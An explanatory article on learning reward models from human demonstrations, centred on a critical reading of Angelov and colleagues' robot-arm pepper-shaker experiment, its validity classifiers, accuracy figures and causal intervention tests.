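# Learning reward models from demonstrations and checking them against intended semantics

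## Reward models, demonstrations and intended meaning

Reward learning is the branch of machine learning that fits a reward function to human behaviour or judgements. A reward function scores states, actions or sequences of them by how desirable they are, and engineers then train a robot or language model to behave in ways that score highly. But a reward function can agree with every example a person gave and still differ from what the person meant.

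In *Using Causal Analysis to Learn Specifications from Task Demonstrations*, Angelov, Hristov and Ramamoorthy (2019) set up a kitchen table across which a robot arm carries a pepper shaker past a glass. The path of the robot's hand is a trajectory, which is a sequence of states, or of states and actions, from the start of a task to its end. A policy is the rule by which the robot chooses its next action. A person gives a demonstration by guiding the arm across the table by hand, and can also demonstrate how the task should not go.

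Angelov and colleagues assigned their demonstrators to user types, groups of people with the same preferences about how the robot should do the task. Careful users keep away from every object, normal users keep away only from cups, and aggressive users take the shortest path. Each type implies a specification, a rule that every trajectory either satisfies or violates. The validity label records whether a trajectory satisfies the specification for a given user type, so a path that brushes past a plate is invalid for a careful user and valid for a normal one. A reward model is a reward function learned from data. A classifier that estimates whether a trajectory is valid also counts as a reward model if its output is used to score trajectories.

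### Why people learn rewards instead of writing them

To write a reward for the table by hand, somebody has to decide how many centimetres from the glass is too near, how long a detour an extra centimetre of clearance is worth, and whether a plastic cup counts. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, noted that it is similarly hard to write down exactly how a driver should trade one aim against another. Some skills are easier to show than to describe. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, give the example of acrobatic robot movements, and add that the helpfulness of a language model's answer is similarly hard to quantify.

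*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats even a written reward as only evidence about the intended one. It treats a demonstration, a comparison between two trajectories and a press of the off switch as the same kind of evidence.

A robot could also copy the demonstrations directly, without learning a reward. Copying limits the robot to the conditions in which the person gave the demonstrations, and it can fail even there. Angelov and colleagues point out that a learner that averages trajectories may merge a path to the left of an object with a path to the right. The averaged path can run into the object. A reward can in principle carry over to a table with a different layout because it represents what the person wanted, but only if the robot has learned the right reward.

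### Inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from the behaviour of an agent assumed to pursue it, perfectly or imperfectly. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) studies agents that pursue it perfectly. The setting is a Markov decision process: a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less.

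Suppose that the reward depends only on the state, and that in state s the demonstrator takes action a*. Let V(s′) be the total discounted reward that the demonstrator's policy collects from state s′ onwards. The demonstrator's policy is optimal exactly when, in every state s and for every alternative action a,

Σ P(s′ | s, a*) V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′),

where both sums run over the possible next states. The reward of the current state drops out of the comparison because the demonstrator receives it whichever action she takes, a step that Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, writes out in full. For a fixed policy, V is a linear function of the unknown rewards. Each comparison is therefore a linear inequality, and a standard linear program can find rewards that satisfy them all.

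A large set of reward functions can make the observed policy optimal, a problem Ng and Russell call degeneracy. They propose choosing the reward that most sharply separates the observed policy from the alternatives. This is a sensible heuristic for breaking ties, but the demonstrations don't guarantee that it will pick the person's own reward.

### The noisy-choice model and beta

Real demonstrators make mistakes. A hand shakes, or a person swings closer to the glass than she meant to, and under the inequalities above one such slip can rule out the reward she had in mind. The field soon turned, as Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, recount, to a model in which better trajectories are merely more probable. In the version of Jeon and colleagues, the probability that a person with reward function r demonstrates the trajectory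 ξ is

P(ξ | r) = exp(β · r(ξ)) / Σ exp(β · r(ξ′)),

where the sum runs over all the trajectories ξ′ that the person could have shown. The probability of a trajectory is thus proportional to exp(β times its reward).

The number β (beta), often called the rationality coefficient, measures how consistently the person picks high-reward trajectories. At β = 0, she picks at random. In the limit as β goes to infinity, she picks only the best trajectories, like Ng and Russell's perfect demonstrator. If there are only two paths, a wide one with reward 1 and a close one with reward 0, a person with β = 1 shows the wide path 73% of the time, and a person with β = 5 shows it more than 99% of the time. To learn from a demonstration, a program multiplies the prior probability of each candidate reward by the probability of the demonstration under that reward, then rescales the results to sum to one.

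Ghosal and colleagues tested how the choice of β affects reward learning by simulating people of known rationality on small coloured grids. They compared a default of β = 1 with a value fitted on calibration tasks, in which the person pursued a reward that the robot already knew. When the simulated people were very noisy, the fitted value gave much lower regret, which is the true reward lost by following a given policy instead of the best one. Overestimating β is riskier than underestimating it, because once a person has made a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of her true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. An overestimate therefore makes the robot treat slips as strong evidence, while an underestimate mostly leaves it less sure. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) still describes a fixed β as the standard approach.

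Several objections are more fundamental than the choice of β. The formula's denominator covers all the trajectories the person had in mind, but nobody observes that full set, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess about it can spoil the inference. If a cable keeps the arm from reaching the left side of the table, a path on the right is no evidence about glasses. In *LESS is More*, Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) object that the formula comes from choices among a few separate options, whereas trajectories vary continuously. If there are a hundred nearly identical paths on the left and one on the right, all with equal reward, the formula gives the left side a probability of 100/101. Their model accounts for the distances between trajectories.

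The broader objection is that a single noise parameter cannot represent people's systematic errors. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite evidence that people discount the future hyperbolically and are often sensitive to risk, whereas most IRL assumes exponential discounting and indifference to risk. At the table, a person who consistently overestimates the size of the shaker will take a wide detour around it every time, and a learner that uses the formula will record her detours as a preference. Ghosal and colleagues find, however, that a fitted β reduces the harm from such biases. The model is probably best treated as a useful approximation whose errors need checking.

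### What the person meant, and the glass on the left

The intended semantics of a label, rule or reward is what the person meant by it in every situation it should cover. This includes situations that no demonstration shows, since the data are always only a sample.

Suppose a normal user gives demonstrations in fifty scenes. In every scene, the glass stands on the left half of the table, placed so that any path through that half comes too near it. Her valid trajectories all pass on the right, and her invalid ones all pass on the left. She means "avoid glasses", but "keep right" fits her demonstrations equally well.

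| Scene | Path | Label under "avoid glasses" | Label under "keep right" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glass on the left | Right side | Valid | Valid |
| Glass on the left | Left side | Invalid | Invalid |
| Glass on the right | Right side | Invalid | Valid |
| Glass on the right | Left side | Valid | Invalid |

The fifty scenes cover only the first two rows, where the rules agree, and five thousand more scenes of the same kind would add no other rows. If the held-out scenes also have the glass on the left, both rules have 100% held-out accuracy, which is the share of labels a model predicts correctly on data not used to train it.

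The noisy-choice model does not solve this problem. If both rules give the same reward to every available path in every scene shown, they give the same probability to every demonstration, whatever the value of β, so the demonstrations do not change the odds between the rules. The learner's inductive biases then determine which rule it learns, and "keep right" has the advantage of being computable from the path alone. Only a change in the glass's position relative to the path can distinguish the two rules. The simplest such scene has the glass on the right, where a robot that learned "keep right" carries the shaker directly past the glass.

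### Several rewards, one set of data

Non-identifiability means that several different reward functions explain the same data equally well. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) show in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that it can persist even with infinite data. By their test, an ambiguity is harmless for a given use if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same outcome in that use.

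Rescaling passes the test in most cases. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change the best policy, on this table or any other. In the noisy-choice formula, doubling the reward and halving β leaves every probability unchanged, so demonstrations alone cannot determine both β and the scale of the reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that β is not identifiable without a calibration reward, which is why Ghosal and colleagues needed their calibration tasks. Scale matters when an engineer adds the learned reward to another term, such as a penalty for energy use, because it then determines their relative weight.

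Potential-based shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from s to s′, where Φ is any function of the state that equals zero at the end of the task. Over a whole trajectory, the added terms cancel except for one that depends only on the starting state. If Φ is minus the distance to the goal in centimetres and there is no discounting, the robot gains 10 points for moving from 60 cm to 50 cm away and loses them if it moves back. Every complete route from 60 cm earns the same 60 points from shaping, so the ranking of routes does not change. Skalse and colleagues credit Ng and others with proving in 1999 that shaping preserves the optimal policies in every Markov decision process.

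That guarantee holds when the bonus depends on the state the robot actually reaches. Many methods compute the reward from only the current state and action, so they give the bonus for a command such as "push forward" because it brought the hand nearer the goal on the old table. If the same command has a different effect on a new robot, the robot still receives the bonus without getting nearer the goal. This shaping is therefore harmless in the setting where the person gave the demonstrations, but it can change behaviour in other settings.

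The all-zero reward is harmful because it gives a robot no reason to avoid anything. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) notes, citing Ng and Russell, that every policy is optimal under this reward, so it is consistent with any demonstrated policy. The noisy-choice model does help distinguish it from other rewards. With the two paths above, ten demonstrations that all take the wide path have a probability of about 0.001 under the all-zero reward and about 0.044 under the reward that favours the wide path by one point at β = 1, so the data favour the second reward by a factor of about 45.

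The glass example shows a different kind of ambiguity, the most serious kind for a robot that has to work at more than one table. Demonstrations do not constrain the reward of states that nobody could reach while giving them, such as a table with the glass on the right. Skalse and colleagues conclude that if training and deployment reach very different states, the learned reward will mostly reflect the algorithm's inductive biases. They also prove that when rewards may depend on the next state, even a change in the probabilities of an action's outcomes can leave the learned reward for that action unconstrained.

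Earlier theoretical work found that demonstrations in as few as two sufficiently different environments can resolve the ambiguity. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) developed a method that chooses the environment for the next demonstration. In their experiments, it needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the baselines to learn an equally transferable reward. They note that a robotics laboratory can easily rearrange objects, while each demonstration takes a skilled person's time. Their guarantees assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, and the learned reward may still have errors in other environments that no choice among the available ones can remove. For example, if every available table has its glass on the left, the demonstrations will not reveal what the person thinks of glasses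 on the right.

A reward model learned from demonstrations therefore raises three questions. The first is what the label means. "Valid" may mean that a trajectory satisfied one user's rule, that it reached the goal, or only that somebody liked it. The second is how the label enters the training objective. Angelov and colleagues train a classifier to predict it, whereas Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, rank bad demonstrations below the agent's own attempts, so the same label affects training differently. The third is what test could show that the model learned something other than the intended meaning. At the table, one can keep the path on the right and move the glass from left to right. A model that learned "avoid glasses" must then change its output from valid to invalid, while one that learned "keep right" will still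 output valid.

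## Careful, normal and aggressive users moving a pepper shaker

Angelov and colleagues scattered utensils, plates, bowls and glasses across the kitchen table and assigned each demonstrator one of the three user types: careful (avoid every object), normal (avoid only cups) or aggressive (avoid nothing and take the shortest path). The demonstrators guided the arm from the bottom left of the table to the top right several times in each scene. They had to follow their type's rule on some paths and break it on others.

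Each training example consists of an overhead picture of the table, one path and a label v, which is 1 if the path is valid and 0 if it is invalid. Each user type had 20 training scenes with 10 labelled paths per scene, for a total of 200 paths. Angelov and colleagues also prepared 20 test scenes with items that did not appear in training.

A year earlier, Angelov and Ramamoorthy (2018) had tried a similar model without human demonstrators, in *Learning from demonstration of trajectory preferences through causal modeling and inference*. In their simulated kitchen, a program with preferences written into its rules supplied 10 paths in each of 1,000 random scenes, each containing one or two objects, either knives or plates. Switching to human demonstrators made the data more realistic, but there was much less of it.

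### Fifteen numbers for the scene and two for the path

A 100 by 100 pixel picture with three colour values per pixel contains 30,000 numbers. With only 20 scenes per type, a classifier trained on raw pixels could easily fit accidental details, so Angelov and colleagues first compressed the picture. Their encoder is a convolutional network, which slides small filters over the image, followed by a layer that reduces the result to 15 numbers. A second network, the decoder, is trained to rebuild the picture from those numbers. Together they form a variational autoencoder, in which the encoder outputs a probability distribution over the 15 numbers instead of a single set of values.

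The path needs far fewer numbers. The robot's hand moved in a plane above the table, so its height carried no information, and Angelov and colleagues described the remaining two-dimensional path as a Bezier curve. This is a smooth curve defined by a few control points. With a start p₀, an end p₁ and one central control point c, its position is

B(t) = (1 − t)² p₀ + 2t(1 − t) c + t² p₁,

as t runs from 0 to 1. Every path has the same start and end, so the two coordinates of c describe it completely. The control point pulls the curve towards itself. At t = ½ the curve is at (p₀ + 2c + p₁)/4, so moving c by 10 cm moves the middle of the path by 5 cm.

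A classifier with three fully connected layers takes the 15 numbers for the scene and the two for the path. It outputs C, an estimate of the probability that the path is valid. Angelov and colleagues give C a subscript for the user type, so there is one classifier each for careful, normal and aggressive users.

The short description of the path is a curve with one central control point. Such a curve bends in only one direction, so it cannot pass to the left of a glass and then to the right of a plate. The description also leaves out speed, pauses and the tilt of the shaker. If a careful demonstrator thought a path acceptable only because she slowed down near the glass, the classifier could not learn that, because its input does not include speed.

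The journal version, *From Demonstrations to Task-Space Specifications* (Angelov, Hristov and Ramamoorthy, 2020), repeats the tabletop model and its results. It drops the Bezier restriction only for an additional simulated drill task, which it uses to estimate distance thresholds around objects.

### The three terms of the loss

Training adjusts the encoder, decoder and classifier together to minimise the loss

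L = −α E[log p(I | z)] + β KL(q(z | I) ‖ p(z)) − γ [v log C + (1 − v) log(1 − C)].

Here, I is the picture and z is its 15-number code. The encoder gives q(z | I), the distribution over codes for that picture, and the decoder gives p(I | z), the probability of the picture given a code. The weights α, β and γ set how much each term counts. This β is unrelated to the rationality coefficient in the noisy-choice model.

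The first term measures reconstruction error, which is large when the decoder cannot rebuild the picture, so minimizing it pushes the encoder to keep information about what is on the table. But it weights objects by their effect on the pixels. A thin fork may cover only 50 of the 10,000 pixels, so a rebuilt picture without it would have a small error, even though the fork matters a great deal to a careful user.

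The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it penalises the encoder when the distribution of its codes differs from a standard normal distribution with independent dimensions. For one number in the code, with mean m and variance s², the penalty is ½(m² + s² − ln s² − 1), which is zero only if m = 0 and s² = 1. Angelov and colleagues hoped that a suitable weight on this term would give a disentangled code, in which one number might record an object's horizontal position, another its vertical position and a third its colour. They do not report measuring whether it did.

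The last term, the cross-entropy, compares the classifier's output with the label. For a valid path, it is 0.11 if C is 0.9, 0.69 if C is 0.5 and 2.30 if C is 0.1, so confident mistakes are penalised heavily. For an invalid path, the same values apply to 1 − C. Training also passes this error back into the encoder, and Angelov and colleagues hypothesised that this would make the encoder keep the features on which validity depends. Only this term depends on the demonstrator's judgement, so given the same pictures, the other two would be identical for a careful and an aggressive user.

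Angelov and colleagues chose the weights by experiment so that no term would overwhelm the others. Angelov and Ramamoorthy had used weights of 1 for reconstruction, 10 for the KL divergence and 10 million for cross-entropy. The terms can differ greatly in size before weighting, so these weights do not show that the labels dominated training.

### How a classifier serves as a reward

The classifier is a reward model in the sense that a program can search for paths that raise C. *Physically-Aligned Kinesthetic Teaching*, or *PAKT* (2026), similarly trains robots on assembly tasks with a reward of 1 whenever a visual classifier's estimate of success exceeds 0.85, and 0 otherwise. *PAKT*'s classifier judges whether the robot has completed the task. At the kitchen table, every path is built to end at the goal, so the label can describe only how the robot gets there.

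Unlike the IRL methods described earlier, the classifier needs no assumption about how people choose among paths, and it treats each label as correct. But it needs examples of invalid paths, and it doesn't learn how strongly a person prefers one valid path to another. A rise in C from 0.90 to 0.99 means that the classifier is more confident, not that the demonstrator likes the path more.

A yes-or-no label can also be a poor training signal. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained vision-language models to score whole robot episodes in three simulated manipulation tasks. Reinforcement learning did significantly worse with a learned success-or-failure reward than with learned scores for partial progress. Carefulness would be harder to grade than progress towards a goal, because people would have to rate how careful each path was.

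### What the accuracy figures measure

The full model predicted 72% of validity labels correctly when trained on one path per scene and 99% when trained on nine. Both figures are means over ten random selections of the training data. The middle half of the results ranged from 67.3% to 77.5% with one path and from 97.8% to 99.8% with nine.

Angelov and colleagues then trained two models with parts of the loss removed, one without the KL term and one without either picture term, which left only the cross-entropy. The full model had its clearest advantage when there were few paths per scene, and all three models approached perfect accuracy as the number of paths grew. Learning to rebuild the picture seems to have made up for having few labels.

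The 2018 results show the same pattern. With one path per scene, Angelov and Ramamoorthy obtained 60.2% from the cross-entropy alone and 64.8% from the full loss, so the picture terms added 4.6 percentage points. With the full data set, the full loss reached 92.4%, a gain of 27.6 points from the extra paths.

The IRL baseline needed much more data. It used the picture to assign a reward to each point of a path, then chose the path with the highest total. The comparison is hard to interpret because total rewards rank paths but don't set a cut-off between valid and invalid ones. Angelov and colleagues do not explain how they obtained validity predictions from these rewards, or whether the baseline learned from the invalid paths as the classifier did. The result favours their model in this experiment but is weak evidence about IRL in general.

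The benefit of additional paths also has more than one possible explanation. The classifier may have learned how paths relate to objects, or it may have learned which region of control points is valid in each of the 20 training pictures. A lookup table could do the latter by finding the picture and copying the label of the nearest known control point. With nine labelled points spread over a two-dimensional space, it could label a tenth point quite accurately without using any information about glasses.

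Whether the 99% accuracy rules out a lookup table depends on the test scenes, which the description of the test doesn't specify. Angelov and colleagues say they tested accuracy on "unseen trajectories", and their reported results stop at nine of the ten paths available in each scene. This would fit a test on the remaining path in a familiar scene. If they used the 20 scenes with new items instead, a lookup table would be a much less plausible explanation.

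In the abstract, Angelov and colleagues interpret the same 99%, with the same quartiles, differently, claiming that their method identifies the correct user type in 99% of cases "within the specified time". In the results section, 99% is the accuracy of validity predictions, which is also how they define performance when they describe the evaluation. The journal version contains the same discrepancy.

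A program can predict validity perfectly and still be unable to identify the user's type. A wide path that avoids every object is valid for both a careful and a normal user, so that path alone isn't enough to tell which of them demonstrated it. Several valid and invalid paths from the same person could narrow down the type, but Angelov and colleagues do not report how accurately this can be done. The 99% is best read as accuracy at predicting validity when the type is already known.

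### Turning a rejected path into an accepted one

Because the classifier is differentiable, a program can use it to change a path as well as judge one. Angelov and colleagues started with a path that was invalid for the chosen type and kept the scene's 15 numbers constant. They computed the derivative of C with respect to the control point's two coordinates, which gives the direction across the table in which moving the point raises C fastest. The program moved the point a little in that direction and recalculated, repeating this for 30 steps. It then converted the final control point back into a curve that a PR2 humanoid robot could follow.

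They tested this procedure in the scenes with unfamiliar items. The table below lists the repair rates and the average validity each classifier assigned to random paths.

| User type | Average validity of a random path | Invalid paths repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.43 | 75% |
| Normal | 0.62 | 95% |
| Aggressive | 1.00 | 100% |

This order is expected because a careful user leaves less of the table available. In one scene, the careful classifier moved the path away from both the cup and the other items. The normal classifier ignored the bowl but moved the path as far from the cup as possible. A shorter detour might have satisfied a normal user equally well, since she only asked the robot to avoid cups, but the procedure does not reward staying close to the original path.

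Angelov and colleagues evaluated repair by "marking the validity of the resulting trajectory", but they don't say who or what marked it. If the demonstrators or the researchers did, a repair rate of 95% is good evidence that the normal classifier captured some of the intended rule, because the items were new. If the classifier's own output was used, the rates measure only how often 30 steps raised that output far enough. A classifier that had learned "keep right" could then reach 100% by moving every path to the right, even those that ended up beside a glass.

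The number of repaired paths is also missing. All three rates are multiples of 5%, which is consistent with one path in each of the 20 test scenes. If so, the careful classifier succeeded in 15 of 20 attempts, and the 95% confidence interval for its success rate is about 51% to 91%.

A more recent robot planner separates searching for a plan from judging it. Ravula and Ramesh (2026), in *Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Aware Latent-Space Motion Planning*, also compress the robot's state with a variational autoencoder and move through the compressed space by gradient steps, but a separate geometric simulator then checks every plan. A plan succeeds only if the hand finishes within 10 mm of the target and no point on the path collides with an obstacle. Physical collision is easier to check independently than a person's idea of "careful". The equivalent check for "careful" would be a label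 from someone who had not seen the classifier's output.

Ravula and Ramesh also explain why gradient steps can stall. A classifier's output usually comes from a sigmoid function, which maps any score to between 0 and 1 and flattens near both ends. The derivative of C contains the factor C(1 − C), which is 0.25 when C is 0.5 and about 0.01 when C is 0.01. If the underlying score has the same slope in both cases, a firmly rejected path therefore moves about 25 times more slowly than a borderline one. This may explain some of the careful classifier's failures, although Angelov and colleagues do not break them down.

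Taking the gradient of log C instead would help with firmly rejected paths, but it would not solve everything, since Ravula and Ramesh's baseline already used a logarithm and a softened sigmoid. They replaced the classifier with a barrier function, a signed score that is positive in safe states and has no sigmoid to flatten it. Their planner corrects any step that would reduce the safety margin too much. With one fixed obstacle, it succeeded in 75.6% of cases, compared with 63.6% for the best of 35 classifier configurations. Success fell to 33.0% when the obstacles varied at random, so better gradients alone did not make the planner reliable in new scenes.

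High accuracy does not guarantee useful gradients either. A classifier's output counts as correct if it falls on the right side of 0.5. The classifier could correctly reject a path 4 cm from a glass while its gradient there points towards the glass, and then the first repair step would make the path worse. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) reports a related problem with learned rewards. Penalising errors in the reward's gradient, as well as in its value, reduced constraint violations in all five test environments, including a drop from 133.5 to 51.1 in one of them. That remedy needs the true reward's gradient, which nobody has for a demonstrator's preferences.

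Searching for a high score can also lead to inputs that the model greatly overrates. *RoMA* (Yu, Ahn and colleagues, 2021) describes this danger for neural networks trained on a fixed data set. Describing the path with only two numbers helps here because the search can produce only smooth curves between the same two points, which leaves little room for strange solutions. The search can still move the control point outside the region that the demonstrations covered, and the KL term does not prevent this because it applies only to the picture's code.

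### Acted roles and labels that mean too little

The demonstrators were acting as careful, normal or aggressive users, which made the experiment easier to assess because Angelov and colleagues knew which rule each person was supposed to follow. *Exploiting Prior Knowledge in Preferential Learning of Individualized Autonomous Vehicle Driving Styles* (2025) used a similar approach. It instructed advanced drivers to drive either comfortably or quickly, and collected 22 laps of a 2.4 km track from them.

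Acting probably also makes the types look more distinct than they are. Someone told to avoid every object may exaggerate the detours and apply the rule more consistently than they would in their own kitchen. Angelov and colleagues motivate their method with preferences that people don't articulate, such as habits carried over from other tasks, but here the instructions stated the preference. The experiment therefore tests whether the method can recover an assigned rule, and gives weaker evidence about whether it can recover an unspoken one, especially when the robot must also infer the person's type.

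*StyleDrive* (2025) labels clips of natural driving after the fact as aggressive, normal or conservative, using both written rules and a vision-language model. A clip is aggressive if either method labels it so, conservative only if both do, and normal otherwise, with human review of edge cases. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Composable Driving Style for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, object that labels on slow or nearly stationary clips, such as a car waiting in traffic, reveal more about the scene than about the driver. They instead compare trained driving policies across the same set of scenes. Giving careful, normal and aggressive users the same arrangements of objects on the kitchen table would serve the same purpose.

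The aggressive type has a different problem: its label may exclude almost nothing. Its stated meaning includes taking the shortest path, so on a strict reading only the straight line from start to finish is valid, and nearly every random curve should fail. Yet the aggressive classifier gave random paths an average validity of 1.00. Angelov and colleagues comment that all these paths solved the problem, which suggests that "valid" meant "reaches the goal". If so, the label doesn't measure the person's preference for short paths, because every path in the data set reaches the goal.

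If nearly every path counts as valid, a classifier that outputs "valid" for every input will be almost perfectly accurate, and the 100% repair rate is equally easy to achieve. In the published examples, the aggressive classifier left paths unchanged even when they passed through objects, and it is unclear which invalid paths needed repair. The demonstrators had to produce some paths that broke their user type's rule, but Angelov and colleagues do not describe such a path for an aggressive user.

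A user type that is easy to classify could also raise the overall accuracy. If the reported figures average the three types equally and the aggressive classifier was always right, the 72% with one path per scene would imply an average of only 58% for the careful and normal classifiers. With nine paths per scene, that average would be 98.5%, so the easy type would barely raise the overall accuracy.

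A common response to uneven labels is to give the rarer label more weight during training. *Robometer* (2026), a general reward model for robots, does this for its success predictions because most frames in its videos show an unfinished task. Weighting cannot help if the data contain no invalid paths. Reporting accuracy separately for the valid and invalid paths of each type would at least reveal a classifier that accepts everything.

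## Testing the tabletop model by changing the scene

A classifier could score well on the kitchen table by copying the labels of similar paths in its training pictures. Angelov and colleagues also tested the classifier by adding one object to a pictured scene, keeping everything else fixed, and comparing its average output on random paths before and after. This is an intervention, a deliberate change to one input to see whether the model's output changes as the intended rule requires.

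By definition, the careful user avoids every object, while the normal user avoids only cups. Adding a bowl should therefore make the careful user's classifier reject more paths but not change the normal user's classifier's output. A classifier that had learned "keep right" would give the same output whatever was on the table.

### Observing a glass and adding one

A structural causal model is a list of variables, each with an equation that computes it from its direct causes and some random noise. Angelov and colleagues use four variables: the code for the picture, the control point of the path, the user type and the validity of the path. In their diagram, arrows run from the first three variables to validity. Their written formula makes every variable a cause of every other, so validity would help determine the picture, but they presumably intended the structure in the diagram.

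The notation do(X := x) means that an experimenter sets X to the value x instead of letting its own equation determine it, and leaves all the other equations unchanged. Setting a variable can give a different result from observing it. Suppose glasses appear mostly on crowded tables. Tables with a glass will then have fewer valid paths than tables without one, even if the demonstrators cared only about the crowding. Adding a glass to every table removes this confusion because the other objects stay where they are.

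Two causal models can generate identical data and still differ under intervention. Angelov (2020), in *Composing diverse policies for long-horizon tasks*, illustrates this with labelled images. In the first model, a person receives a label and produces an image to match it. In the second, the person's intention produces both the label and the image. If an experimenter changes the label, the image changes only in the first model.

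Angelov and colleagues first changed the user type, do(S := s), while keeping the scenes and paths the same. This produced the three averages for random paths listed earlier beside the repair rates. Since each type has its own classifier, changing the type just swaps one classifier for another. The results show that the classifiers learned different things, but not whether any of them learned the right thing. The averages can also hide differences, since two classifiers may accept the same number of paths but not the same ones. The published maps of control points are more informative because they show that the careful and normal classifiers classify the same paths near the cutlery and the glass differently.

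The other intervention, do(Z_I := z_new), changes the picture. Here z_new is the encoder's code for the scene with an extra object overlaid. Angelov and colleagues placed the object at random and tried every combination of user type and object type.

### Adding bowls, plates, cutlery and glasses

The entries below are average validity scores for random paths.

| Object added | Careful | Normal | Aggressive |
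|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Bowl | 0.27 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Plate | 0.28 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Cutlery | 0.31 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Glass | 0.30 | 0.48 | 1.00 |

The normal column is the best evidence in the table, because under the intended rule only the glass should change the output. The glass lowered the average by 0.14, while the other objects moved it by 0.01 at most. Pasted objects may have odd edges or lighting, but if an unfamiliar patch were enough to lower the normal classifier's output, a pasted bowl would have lowered it too.

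The careful classifier became stricter whichever object was added, as "avoid every object" predicts. Its average fell by between 28% (cutlery) and 37% (a bowl). But a classifier that rejected more paths as the picture became more cluttered would produce the same pattern. Every object should matter under the careful user's rule, so none can serve as a control for clutter. The normal results can't serve as one either, because they come from a separate classifier.

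Varying an object's distance from the path would distinguish the two explanations. If the tester pastes a bowl beside a path and then at the far corner of the table, a classifier that has learned to avoid objects should reject the path only when the bowl is close to it. One that responds to clutter should lower its output in both cases. Averaging over random positions obscures this difference.

For the aggressive type, Angelov and colleagues conclude that the model is "not reacting to the scene distribution". This fits the stated meaning that she avoids nothing, but a program that always outputs 1 would produce the same column. She is also meant to take the shortest path, which adding objects cannot test because it leaves the length of every path unchanged.

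The relevant test is to change the path. If the start and end are 100 cm apart, moving the control point 50 cm sideways from the middle of the straight line makes the path about 15% longer, so a classifier that had learned "takes the shortest path" should lower its output. This classifier's average output of 1.00 on random paths, many of which must have been detours, suggests that it would not.

Each entry is an average probability, not a count of accepted paths. When a bowl lowers the careful average by 0.16, about 16 paths in every 100 may have gone from clearly valid to clearly invalid, or the output may have fallen by 0.16 on every path, with only a few crossing the cut-off at 0.5. A robot that follows the cut-off would behave very differently in the two cases. Angelov and colleagues call the changes significant, but they describe no statistical test and do not give the number of paths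 or scenes behind each average.

In the earlier simulation, unlike the kitchen experiment, the intended rule existed in code. In scenes with one object, Angelov and Ramamoorthy found an average validity of 0.24 when the object was a knife and 0.43 when it was a plate. The lower value for knives fits a demonstrator who keeps further from them. They could have run the coded rule on the same paths to check whether these values were correct, but they report only the model's averages.

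They also intervened on the compressed codes, using 100,000 random points. The average validity was 0.26 without an intervention, 0.20 after fixing the path and 0.34 after fixing the scene. This shows that the output depends on both the path and the scene, which would be true of almost any trained classifier. Adding a glass is a much better test because the intended rule predicts what should happen.

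### What pasted objects leave untested

Angelov and colleagues test only the trained models, using them as surrogates for the demonstrators because, they explain, testing people in so many altered scenes would be prohibitive. This relies on the models having captured the demonstrators' rules, which is what is in doubt. If a classifier has learned the wrong rule, the test will accurately describe that rule instead of the demonstrators' rule.

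The kitchen experiment partly avoids this problem because the researchers assigned the roles and so knew what result to expect for each type. A tester would have no expected result for a real user who has never stated her preference, but could still draw the same path on a picture with and without the added glass and ask the demonstrator to label both. With even twenty such pairs, the tester could compare the classifier's labels with the person's own instead of with a description of her role.

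Angelov and colleagues could add objects but had no realistic way of removing them. Adding a glass tests whether it can make a valid path invalid, while removing one would test whether the glass was the reason for a rejection. For example, a classifier might learn "keep right and avoid glasses" because most glasses in training stood on the left. It would pass the addition test, since a new glass on the right lowers its output. The mistake would show only if the tester removed a glass from the left and the classifier still rejected paths across that empty half of the table.

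The tester also chooses what to vary. Angelov and colleagues varied the bowls, plates, cutlery and glasses, and they acknowledge that their analysis can only use a limited set of symbols that people understand. They did not vary the lighting or the colour of the table, so their results would not show whether the classifier had come to depend on either.

Finally, the model's sensitivity to a glass does not show why glasses matter. A normal user might avoid them because they break, tip over or may be full. A classifier could also have learned to avoid small circles, since an upright glass looks like one from above. Angelov and colleagues suggest the rule "look out for glass-like objects", which does not specify what counts as glass-like. Testing the model with a steel beaker, an empty plastic cup and a glass lying on its side would help distinguish some of these explanations. The difference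 matters for a kitchen robot because a person who worries about spills would want it to treat a full mug like a glass.

### Fitting a distance to valid and invalid paths

A robot that correctly identifies which objects matter must also determine how much room to leave around them. The journal version estimates this distance in a separate experiment, in which three participants moved a drill past two objects in a two-dimensional simulation of a workbench.

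The simplest rule of this kind is "stay more than T pixels from the object". If a valid path came as close as 60 pixels, T must be less than 60, or the rule would have made that path invalid. If an invalid path came no closer than 40 pixels, and nothing else was wrong with it, T must be at least 40. Estimating T requires both kinds of path, because a T of zero would fit all the valid paths and an enormous T would fit all the invalid ones.

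This explains a result that Angelov and colleagues describe as counter-intuitive. One needs more examples of acceptable paths to be more confident about the largest safety distance a person might want, and examples of unacceptable paths to be more confident about the smallest. An acceptable path at 100 pixels adds nothing if another has passed at 60, so the most useful demonstrations are close to the boundary.

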